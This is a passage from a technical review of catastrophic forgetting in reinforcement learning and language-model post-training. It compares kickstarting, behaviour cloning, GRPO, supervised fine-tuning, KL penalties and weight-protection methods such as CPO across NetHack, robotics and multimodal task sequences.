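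In NetHack, the old policy had imitated a competent player throughout the game, so its behaviour was a useful guide in the close states too. Kickstarting also corrects the agent in situations caused by its own mistakes, which may never come up in AutoAscend's games. As the agent gets deeper into the dungeon, the penalty begins to apply there as well.

The coefficients may account for part of kickstarting's lead. The kickstarting coefficient started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 training steps, while the cloning coefficient stayed at 2. The kickstarted agent could therefore depart more and more from a teacher that scored only 5,000.

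*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visited on the old task. An average over the new policy's states could miss large changes, because the new policy may no longer reach the states where the old skill applies. The same issue applies to language models, with prompts in place of game states.

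The target of the penalty also matters. Many robot-learning methods train a policy to imitate a dataset and keep the imitation term during reinforcement learning. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) reports that when the original data are no longer available, this term trains the policy to copy the agent's own recent actions, which erases the old behaviour instead of preserving it. Multiplying the term's weight by anything from 0.1 to 10 did not prevent this.

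The solution was to freeze the imitation-trained model. In the simplest version, the frozen model proposes several actions, and a value estimate that is still being trained picks the best one. On a task with two cubes, success after a million steps was 0.85 when imitation stopped immediately and 0.40 when it continued throughout. A version that trains a separate policy needed a pull towards the frozen model, much like kickstarting. Without this pull, its success fell to zero. Freezing worked only if the model could represent several good actions in the same situation. With a simple bell-shaped distribution over actions, performance still collapsed.

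### The Sokoban levels

One branch of the NetHack dungeon contains puzzles named after the game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving them earns no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is very valuable later. AutoAscend can solve these puzzles, and the pretrained policy had learned some of this skill.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested the agents from 200 saved games at the entrance to Sokoban. The plain agent lost its Sokoban skill as it turned to strategies that earned points sooner. Kickstarting also preserved the skill poorly, because the agent never reached Sokoban early in training and so the penalty didn't apply there. Cloning on stored states preserved the skill by training the agent on AutoAscend's solutions throughout.

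The discount factor was 0.999999, so a reward 35,000 steps away still counted for 97% of its value. But an agent that almost never survives long enough to benefit from the equipment gets no evidence that the puzzles are worth solving.

In complete games, the cloning agent averaged 0.00 on the measure of Sokoban progress because, although it remembered how to solve the puzzles, it didn't get deep enough to reach them. The kickstarted agent averaged 0.04. It went deeper but had largely forgotten how to solve the puzzles. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

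Wołczyk and colleagues identify the open problem of how retention methods could distinguish behaviour the agent should keep from behaviour it should forget. As with gathering wood and picking flowers, reward alone does not separate the two.

Changing the reward is another way to get an agent to Sokoban. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents from scratch for 40 billion steps and rewarded them for seeing new parts of the map. The entrance to Sokoban is a staircase leading up, and ordinary PPO agents learned only to go down. Agents with an extra reward for going back up began to find it. The most successful agents, which had a controller that could adjust the weights of five rewards during play, found Sokoban about twice as often as the next best. These agents had no earlier skill to forget, but they needed far more practice to reach Sokoban.

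Imitation before reinforcement learning still helps in NetHack. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues trained language models to play by choosing from a library of 78 skills written as code, such as exploring or fighting. Imitating a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final progress score from 3.45% to 4.46% for one model and from 4.36% to 5.25% for another. Unlike the plain agent of 2024, both models improved on the scores they had after imitation. One likely reason is that the library does not change during training, so the models can forget when to use a skill but not how to carry it out. The runs were also short, at 264 updates. Cupiał and colleagues note that their agents are still far from completing the game.

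### When the old policy is a poor guide

Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention methods can hurt if the old policy is poor, because they keep the new policy from improving on it. They add that it may be hard to identify the states where the old behaviour is worth protecting.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple test for agents that learn from a fixed dataset before they practise. The test compares the pretrained policy's average reward with the average reward in the dataset. If the policy's average is higher, training should preserve the policy. If the dataset's average is higher, training should keep replaying the data and put less emphasis on preserving the policy.

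This rule was right in 45 of 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining method, which included simulated walking, maze navigation and manipulation. The opposite of its prediction happened in only 3. It was right in 43 of the 55 cases where the policy and dataset clearly differed in quality. In the other 8, the two were about equally good and the rule predicted that the choice would not matter, which was true in only 2.

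Replaying old data may be unnecessary if the pretrained policy is good enough. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) concludes that replay mainly prevents the value estimate from diverging when online fine-tuning begins. Collecting a few attempts with the pretrained policy before the first update also prevented this and led to faster learning. Islam and colleagues tried a similar warm-up of 25,000 steps, which prevented the complete collapse that occurred under continued imitation, but freezing the imitation-trained model still gave much better results.

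Sun and colleagues have the agent briefly try three policies at the start of each new task: one that combines what it learned on all earlier tasks, the one from the latest task, and a random one. The agent then starts from whichever earns the most reward. If that is the combined policy, the agent can also imitate it early in training. The test guards against building on a policy that is bad at the new task. But it measures only early reward, so it would undervalue a policy whose skills apply mainly in far states, such as one that can clear Room 7 but cannot get out of Room 1.

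## Language models trained on one new task: drift in KL as a predictor of forgetting

In the game and robot experiments, researchers could test an old skill by returning the agent to a situation where it applied. A language model has too many old abilities to test them all. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a model tends to forget more the further its answers on the new task drift from the original model's, measured in KL, so drift might indicate forgetting without a test of every ability. The paper also found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less drift than supervised training, even without a KL penalty. Later experiments mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but in some of them drift predicts forgetting poorly.

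### Comparing the methods at equal scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of answers, often from a stronger model, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on its own latest answers. Shenfeld and colleagues applied both methods to the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For supervised training, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and no KL penalty. They then tested the model's general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA, to pick up a can in simulation and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

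A run that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing a single run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they found the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both new and old tasks. They then fitted a curve through the models within two points of the frontier, so they could compare the methods' old-task scores at the same new-task score.

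As the new-task score rose, old-task scores stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training. The fall was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Increasing model size did not prevent forgetting, since supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general abilities but also lost many of them while learning chemistry.

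### Forgetting plotted against drift

Shenfeld and colleagues needed more training runs to look for the cause than was practical with language models, so they built a small task. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct, so many different policies score 100%. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

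The researchers trained about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved partway through training. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The two versions had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL from the original network, averaged over the digit pictures, the points from all methods fell on one curve.

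A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The R² was about 0.5 for changes in the network's internal activations and between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in its weights, with 0.58 for the Fisher-weighted change that EWC penalises. The fit with KL was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

If forgetting depends on drift rather than on the algorithm, supervised training on suitable answers should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each picture, the distribution over the correct digits closest to the original network's, and drew the training labels from it. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the labels came from a network trained by reinforcement learning,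 supervised training matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

These tests are stronger evidence than the correlation because they changed the drift while keeping the algorithm the same. However, they used only the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know why a large drift on the new task damages unrelated skills, though interference is one candidate.

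### Why on-policy training finds nearby solutions

Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by algebra in 40% of attempts, by trial and error in 9% and by drawing a graph in 1%, and gets it wrong in the other 50%. Each policy in this table always gets it right:

| Policy | Algebra | Trial and error | Graph | Reverse KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
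| Algebra only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| All methods equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Graph only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

(Forward KL would be infinite in every row, because these policies never give the wrong answers that the original sometimes gave.)

For any policy that always succeeds, reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −ln S + KL(π ‖ π_ref restricted to correct answers)

Here S is the original success rate. The first part, 0.69 in this example, is unavoidable for any policy that is always right. The second part is zero only if the policy keeps the original proportions among the correct methods. Sampling from the original model and discarding the wrong answers gives this policy.

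On-policy training does something similar in small steps, moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones that the model already tends to give. The model rarely draws a graph, so training rarely reinforces graphs. Once every sampled answer is correct, all advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. Supervised training on answers from a teacher that always draws graphs keeps changing the model, even on problems it already solves by algebra.

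Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy under idealised conditions, which they note neural networks do not generally meet. Rad and colleagues showed that plain gradient steps also favour whichever correct method is most common. In this example, such steps produce a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, uses algebra 96% of the time and has a reverse KL of 0.76. The minimum reverse KL for that success rate is 0.64, so this policy is not the closest possible, but it is much closer than the graph-only policy.

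Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference in forgetting by trying two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and forgot about as little as GRPO. The other trained on fixed sets of correct and incorrect answers from other models and forgot about as much as supervised training. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain the difference.

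Forgetting in supervised training also depends on which teacher supplies the answers. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy of the base model that works on the training problems, while supervised training strengthens only those that the teacher demonstrates. In the paper's experiments, training on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more similar to the teacher's. On one difficult science test outside its training data, the supervised Qwen model scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

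### The KL penalty or the on-policy data?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the KL penalty accounts for the lower forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For supervised training, they used answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated and filtered them for correctness. GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others, including mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

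| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

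On instruction following, supervised training also produced larger gains, which may partly explain why it caused more forgetting. On the other tasks, GRPO produced similar or larger gains with almost no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0). The balance of gains and losses was similar in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. They conclude that on-policy data, not the penalty, is the main reason for the low forgetting.

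The penalty mattered much more in the Minecraft experiments, probably because the VPT agent had to preserve skills through a long stretch with little reward, whereas these language models could earn rewards early on.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model must have generated its training data. In one supervised experiment, the original model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the correct ones were used throughout training. By the formula above, these answers come from the successful policy closest to the original model, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

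The likely explanation is that a handful of long answers is a poor sample of all the answers a model could give. Training repeatedly on the same texts makes them more likely, so the policy can end up far from the original even though the original policy generated the data. This is much less of a problem in the digit task, which has only ten possible answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts prevented most of the forgetting, and it takes less compute than generating them at every update.

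### Old and new behaviour as shares of a mixture

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model whose outputs are a mixture of old and new behaviour. Let s be the share of old behaviour. (They call it β, which here means the KL coefficient.) In the simplest case, the two behaviours have no outputs in common. Supervised training on examples of the new behaviour then minimises

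KL(p_new ‖ π) = −ln(1 − s) + the model's error on the new behaviour

The first term is 1.39 at s = 0.75, 0.69 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 0. Training therefore drives s, the share of old behaviour, to zero even if the model already reproduces both behaviours perfectly, because putting probability on old behaviour never lowers the training loss.

The log-odds of the share s fall at a rate proportional to s, so the decline slows as s shrinks. With a learning rate of 1, s drops from 0.75 to 0.1 in about 12 updates but takes about 104 updates in total to reach 0.01. Stopping early therefore keeps some of the old behaviour.

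Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL towards a target distribution. If old behaviour has a share w in that target, the objective is

KL(π ‖ p_target) = s · ln(s/w) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − w)) + the weighted errors on each behaviour

Apart from the errors, this is lowest at s = w, so the old behaviour keeps its intended share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show that if the old and new behaviours are far apart and the model already gets the old one right, training on the new one barely distorts the old one. For two bell-shaped distributions whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the bound on this distortion contains the factor e^(−δ²/8), which is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

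However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the supervised target contains only new behaviour, while the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour by assumption. Changing the targets reverses the result. If a tenth of the supervised data shows old behaviour, the model settles at s = 0.1, and reverse KL towards a target with no old behaviour would drive s to zero.

Chen and colleagues' simulations also show that the direction of KL does not by itself determine how much a model forgets. When the model could represent only a single bell curve, forward KL preserved slightly more of the old behaviour than reverse KL. Reverse KL preserved more when the model had two curves, but it too caused forgetting when the new target was far from where the model started.

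In real reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether the target includes the old behaviour. The target is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by e^(reward/β). Suppose old behaviour on a prompt earns a reward of 0, new behaviour earns 1 and β is 0.05. The odds then shift towards the new behaviour by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the old behaviour's share falls from 0.75 to about six in a billion. The target keeps the original share only if both behaviours earn the same reward. Old abilities can also survive because they concern other prompts, which the reward does not cover, but the mixture model has no prompts, so it cannot describe this case.

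Even with a suitable target, old behaviour can be lost by chance if its share of the sampled answers, s, is small. At s = 0.01, a batch of 64 answers contains no old behaviour about half the time, and the update then resembles training on new behaviour alone. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan suggest replacing a fraction of each batch with stored old examples and reweighting the samples so that the objective stays the same. With a fraction of 10%, fewer than one batch in a thousand would lack old behaviour.

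### When on-policy data makes little difference

Supervised and reinforcement learning differ in several ways at once, including the source of the answers, the objective and the amount of feedback per answer. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) isolated the effect of the answers' source in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, using answers written by either the teacher or the student. They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate.

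Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a learning rate five times higher, regardless of who wrote the answers. With forward KL, using the lower rate barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

This result is compatible with the argument from nearby solutions. In reinforcement learning, on-policy sampling leads the student to the closest successful policy because the reward accepts any correct answer. In these experiments, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities regardless of which model generates the answers, so on-policy sampling does not have that effect.

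*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about self-distillation. In this method, the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a worked solution, and it scores every token the student writes. If the solution uses a graph, the teacher will favour graphs even though algebra would work equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that this teacher's policy is at least as far from the original, in reverse KL, as the closest policy with the same success rate, and usually further.

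In experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-distillation on mathematics raised scores on a competition test from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised them to 44.7%. But self-distillation lowered accuracy on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5%, and GRPO lowered it only to 80.8%. The two methods were not compared at equal mathematics scores, so self-distillation may have forgotten more partly because it learned more. Wang and colleagues also halved the weight changes from self-distillation and kept only their 16 strongest components in each weight matrix. The resulting model scored 50.2% on the competition test and 79.4% on the puzzles, so it still beat GRPO at mathematics and forgot only slightly more than GRPO did.

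### How much drift is too much?

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL in their smaller models and found that its correlation with forgetting across models, methods and tasks was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 in a linear fit). One Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after supervised training on knowledge questions, where its KL was 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, where its KL was 34.9. KL may therefore predict forgetting better among runs on one task than across different tasks.

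Two smaller studies also found exceptions. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that models that drifted more also forgot more on one dataset, but often forgot less on another, although each correlation used only six models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that had drifted almost equally far by a measure other than KL. One retained 83% of its old performance and the other retained 95%.

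Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for a level of drift beyond which a model breaks down. They trained Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems with a range of settings. Helpfulness dropped sharply in all of the models at a KL of about 0.3 per token. In 48 more runs with the Mistral model, most settings produced a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3.

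A reverse KL of 0.3 is the distance between choosing two tokens equally often and choosing one of them 87% of the time. This is a large average over all tokens, because many tokens in a text are nearly certain and their probabilities barely change.

A KL of 0.3 marks a breakdown, but safety scores were already falling at lower values, so it is not a safe limit. Larger models kept more of both abilities at the same KL, and the threshold may also differ for other tasks and kinds of model.

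Sabbaghi and colleagues used this range to prepare models for later fine-tuning. Their method maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL of the current one could have. In practice, this means replacing the average reward with

−κ · ln E[e^(−r/κ)]

where r is the reward and a smaller κ gives more weight to the worst answers. (They call this parameter λ.) A suitable value is roughly the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the expected drift. For their safety reward, with a standard deviation of 0.07, drift between 0.02 and 0.3 gives a κ between 0.35 and 0.09, and 0.2 worked best in the experiments.

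They also trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on programming. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 73% to 42% after ordinary GRPO but only to 65% with the new method, while programming scores were almost the same for both methods. Later drift therefore damages some models less than others that started with the same score.

### The same coefficient can produce different drift

Drift is a result of the whole run, and the KL coefficient β is only one setting that affects it. In the two-action example, the resting point also depends on the reward advantage Δ. Starting from p = 0.5 with β = 0.2 and no entropy bonus, an advantage of 1 moves the policy to p = 0.993, a reverse KL of 0.65, while an advantage of 0.1 moves it only to p = 0.62, a reverse KL of 0.03. The learning rate and the length of the run also affect drift, because many runs stop before the policy comes to rest.

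In Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, all with β = 0.05, forward KL was 0.4 for a Qwen model trained on knowledge questions and 70.6 for a Llama model trained on Countdown. Ziegler and colleagues found that even on the same task, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL, so they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL.

If training fully optimises the objective, a fixed coefficient β limits the final policy's reverse KL from the reference. The reference has no KL penalty, and the best policy must score at least as well on the objective, so β times its reverse KL cannot exceed the reward it has gained. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, reverse KL is at most 20 nats per answer. This bound is too loose to be much use for predicting forgetting. It also does not limit forward KL, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes it.

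Without a KL penalty there is no such ceiling. Drift can still be small, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, but it can also grow steadily. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares a KL penalty with an entropy bonus that has no reference policy. A 1-billion-parameter model trained stably with the KL penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but with the entropy bonus it needed a rate ten times lower. Even at lower rates, the policy moved further with each update as training went on.

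Monitoring KL during training and adjusting β or the learning rate therefore controls drift more directly than choosing β in advance. But a low average KL on the new task's prompts does not rule out forgetting elsewhere. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can forget how to solve some of its training prompts within a single run. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), a KL penalty on the current task's prompts prevents forgetting over a sequence of tasks only if the earlier prompts were similar enough to the current ones.

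## Task sequences in language and multimodal models: where the KL penalty is measured

Most experiments in the previous section trained a model on a single new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on five tasks in a row, and the models forgot a good deal under standard reinforcement learning. They blame the usual KL penalty, which is measured on prompts from the new task even though the forgetting happens on prompts from the old ones. Other experiments measured the penalty on old prompts instead, and with forward KL this preserved much more of the old skills.

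### Five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had made forgetting look milder than it is. One study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. Another used a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from datasets released between May and October 2025. They chose tasks on which the model, before training on them, scored poorly and gave the correct answers a low probability.

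The tasks, in order, were answering questions about medical images, finding the shortest route across a grid with holes, solving geometry problems, reassembling a jigsaw, and reading financial charts. The models were versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training updated all the weights and lasted 300 steps on the first task and 400 or 600 on each of the others. The table shows average accuracy for the two smaller models. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the new and old policies on whole answers instead of single tokens.

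| Model and method | Each task, just after training on it | All tasks, at the end | Average drop on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 |
| 4B, GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| 4B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |
| 4B, GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 |
| 2B, supervised | 57.5 | 35.3 | 27.8 |
| 2B, GRPO without a KL penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 14.5 |
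| 2B, GRPO with β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| 2B, GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 18.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training, as in the single-task experiments. The comparison is not quite even, because the supervised models learned to give only the final answer, while the reinforcement learning models reasoned step by step.

Accuracy fell most on route-finding. The 4B model reached 85.9% on it with GSPO, then fell to 59.6% after geometry and 39.9% after the jigsaws. With GRPO it ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. One likely reason is that a route counts only if every move is right, so small errors compound. A model that gets each move right 98.5% of the time would complete 86% of ten-move routes, but at 92% it would complete only 43%. The medical task came first and was followed by the most training, yet accuracy on it fell only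 10 or 11 points with either method. Luo and colleagues report a single order of tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a task's position from the effect of the task itself.

The paper concludes that the usual KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only makes the model learn less. But in its reported scores, the penalty cut the average drop by about 40% in both models. In the 2B model, this was partly because the model had learned less route-finding, which peaked at 25.9% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. That model also ended up slightly worse overall with the penalty. Learning less doesn't explain the 4B model's result, because that model learned route-finding better with the penalty (53.9% against 46.1%) and also kept more of it (32.7% against 15.3%). Only one coefficient was tested, so the results can't show whether another value would have done better.

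### A bound on forgetting

The argument for moving the penalty rests on a bound that Luo and colleagues prove. It limits how far the average reward on an old task can change during later training:

|old reward − new reward| ≤ B · √(H · K / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. K is the forward KL per token from the policy saved at the end of the old task, averaged over the old task's prompts and over partial answers written by that policy.

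The proof has four steps:

1. Take one old prompt. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. The difference in average reward on this prompt is at most B times this distance.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL compares the two policies' distributions over whole answers.
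3. Averaging over prompts keeps the inequality true, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average.
4. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the KL between whole answers is the sum of the KLs at each token, which is H · K.

No similar bound holds for KL measured on new prompts. The agent from the start of this reference adds a shared weight and a situation-specific weight to decide whether to swing its tool. At a tree both weights are 1, and it swings with probability 0.88. If training at the furnace lowers the shared weight by 2 and raises the furnace weight by 2, behaviour at the furnace is unchanged, so a penalty measured there is zero whatever β is. At the tree, however, the probability of swinging falls to 0.50. The forward KL at the tree is 0.33, so if swinging earns 1 and not swinging earns 0, the bound allows a loss of up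 to 0.40, and the actual loss is 0.38.

The bound is this tight only for a single choice, because in a long answer the KL adds up over hundreds of tokens. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 percentage points, the total KL must be no more than 0.02 nats per answer, or 0.00004 per token for a 500-token answer. Most of Sabbaghi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs drifted by 0.02 to 0.3 per token, though they measured drift differently. The bound is therefore no use for predicting how much a real model will forget, but it does show which prompts matter.

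The choice of prompts matters more to this argument than the direction of the KL. Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, so reverse KL measured on old prompts, with partial answers from the current policy, would give the same guarantee. The choice of states also mattered in the robot and NetHack experiments, where cloning on stored states protected skills that kickstarting did not.

### Protecting old tasks without old data

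Developers may not be able to keep old prompts because of privacy or cost, so Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), approximates the old-task KL from the weights alone. For small weight changes, this KL is about half the penalty used in elastic weight consolidation. That penalty multiplies each weight's squared change by F_i, a measure of how much the weight affects the old policy's choices, and sums the results. Calculating F_i normally requires old prompts and extra gradient computations.

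CPO instead measures how far each weight moved while the model learned the old task. Policy-gradient updates are proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, and F_i is the average square of that gradient, so weights with a large F_i should tend to move further. After each task, CPO adds the weights that moved most in each weight matrix (2.5% in the two larger models and 10% in the smallest) to a growing protected set. During later tasks, training penalises the average absolute change in the protected weights since the end of the previous task.

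The theory behind this shortcut does not need movement to follow F_i equally closely for every weight. It is enough that a substantial share of the weights with a large F_i respond strongly to training. But the theory assumes plain gradient descent, and the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient and so weakens the link. The ablations on the 4B model are better evidence:

| Method | All tasks, at the end |
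|---|---|
| GSPO, no protection | 55.9 |
| Protecting randomly chosen weights | 56.2 |
| Protecting the weights that moved most, with a squared penalty | 57.4 |
| CPO (the weights that moved most, with an absolute penalty) | 67.3 |

The form of the penalty made a difference of 10 points, so choosing the right weights was evidently not enough. A squared penalty pulls less strongly as a weight nears its old value, so many protected weights can each drift a little. An absolute penalty pulls equally hard on small and large changes, and it left most of the protected weights almost unchanged.

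With CPO, the 4B model learned each new task about as well as with GSPO, but its average drop on the first four tasks was 3.0 points instead of 17.7. The 8B model's drop was 2.2 points instead of 17.3. In both models, KL measured on the old tasks was also far lower with CPO than with GSPO. The 2B model benefited much less. It still lost 14.4 points on average and ended at 23.7% on route-finding.

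On eleven tests of abilities outside the task sequence, the original 4B model averaged 59.5. GSPO lowered this average to 50.9, while CPO raised it to 64.3. Some individual scores still fell with CPO. Accuracy on RealworldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, dropped from 68.2% to 49.4%.

### Varying the coefficient of the usual penalty

If the usual penalty is measured in the wrong place, raising its coefficient should restrict new learning without reliably saving old skills. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, tried this with supervised training. They taught Qwen3-8B from worked answers to questions about finance or science, and added a reverse KL penalty towards the original model on the tokens of those answers. They then tested five other abilities:

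| New task and β | New task | Graduate science | General knowledge | School maths | Programming | Following instructions | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 58.1 | 59.7 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| Finance, 0 | 73.4 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Finance, 0.001 | 73.4 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 24.4 | 26.4 | 23.2 |
| Finance, 0.01 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 26.6 | 21.3 |
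| Finance, 0.1 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Science, 0.001 | 81.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Science, 0.01 | 79.7 | 46.5 | 55.0 | 93.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Science, 0.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 51.9 | 64.3 |

In finance, the strongest penalty lowered the new-task score by 7 points and made forgetting much worse: the model lost all its programming ability. In science, it lowered the score by nearly 6 points compared with the weakest penalty and preserved some programming ability, but little else. No coefficient in either subject came close to preserving the original abilities.

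These results don't apply directly to reinforcement learning. A model trained on answers from another source tends to drift much further than one trained on its own answers, so the penalty had more drift to limit here than it would have had with GRPO. The sweep does show that keeping a model closer to the original on finance answers doesn't necessarily keep it close on programming questions.

Chavan and colleagues restrict the weights instead, as CPO does, but they use only the original weights to choose what to protect. Their method, subspace tuning, splits each weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. It freezes the top 99% and trains only the rest. Over four subjects, the average score on the new task was 75.7%, against 75.8% for ordinary supervised training. Scores on the other five abilities fell by an average of 1.4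 points, against 43.4 for ordinary training. They measured drift on general text from Wikipedia, not on the new task, and found two to four times less with their method.

They also trained on three subjects in turn: finance, pathology and science. With ordinary training, the finance score fell 9 points during the two later stages, whereas subspace tuning kept the score on each subject close to the level it had reached. Recalculating the protected directions during training often helps the model learn the current subject but makes it forget some of the earlier ones. This trade-off is much milder than in ordinary training.

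### Replaying old text with a KL penalty

Developers who have some old data, or a substitute for it, can measure the KL penalty on the inputs where forgetting happens. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) compares two ways of using such data during supervised training. Ordinary replay trains the model to predict the next token of the old text. The other method uses the old text only as input for measuring forward KL from a frozen copy of the model.

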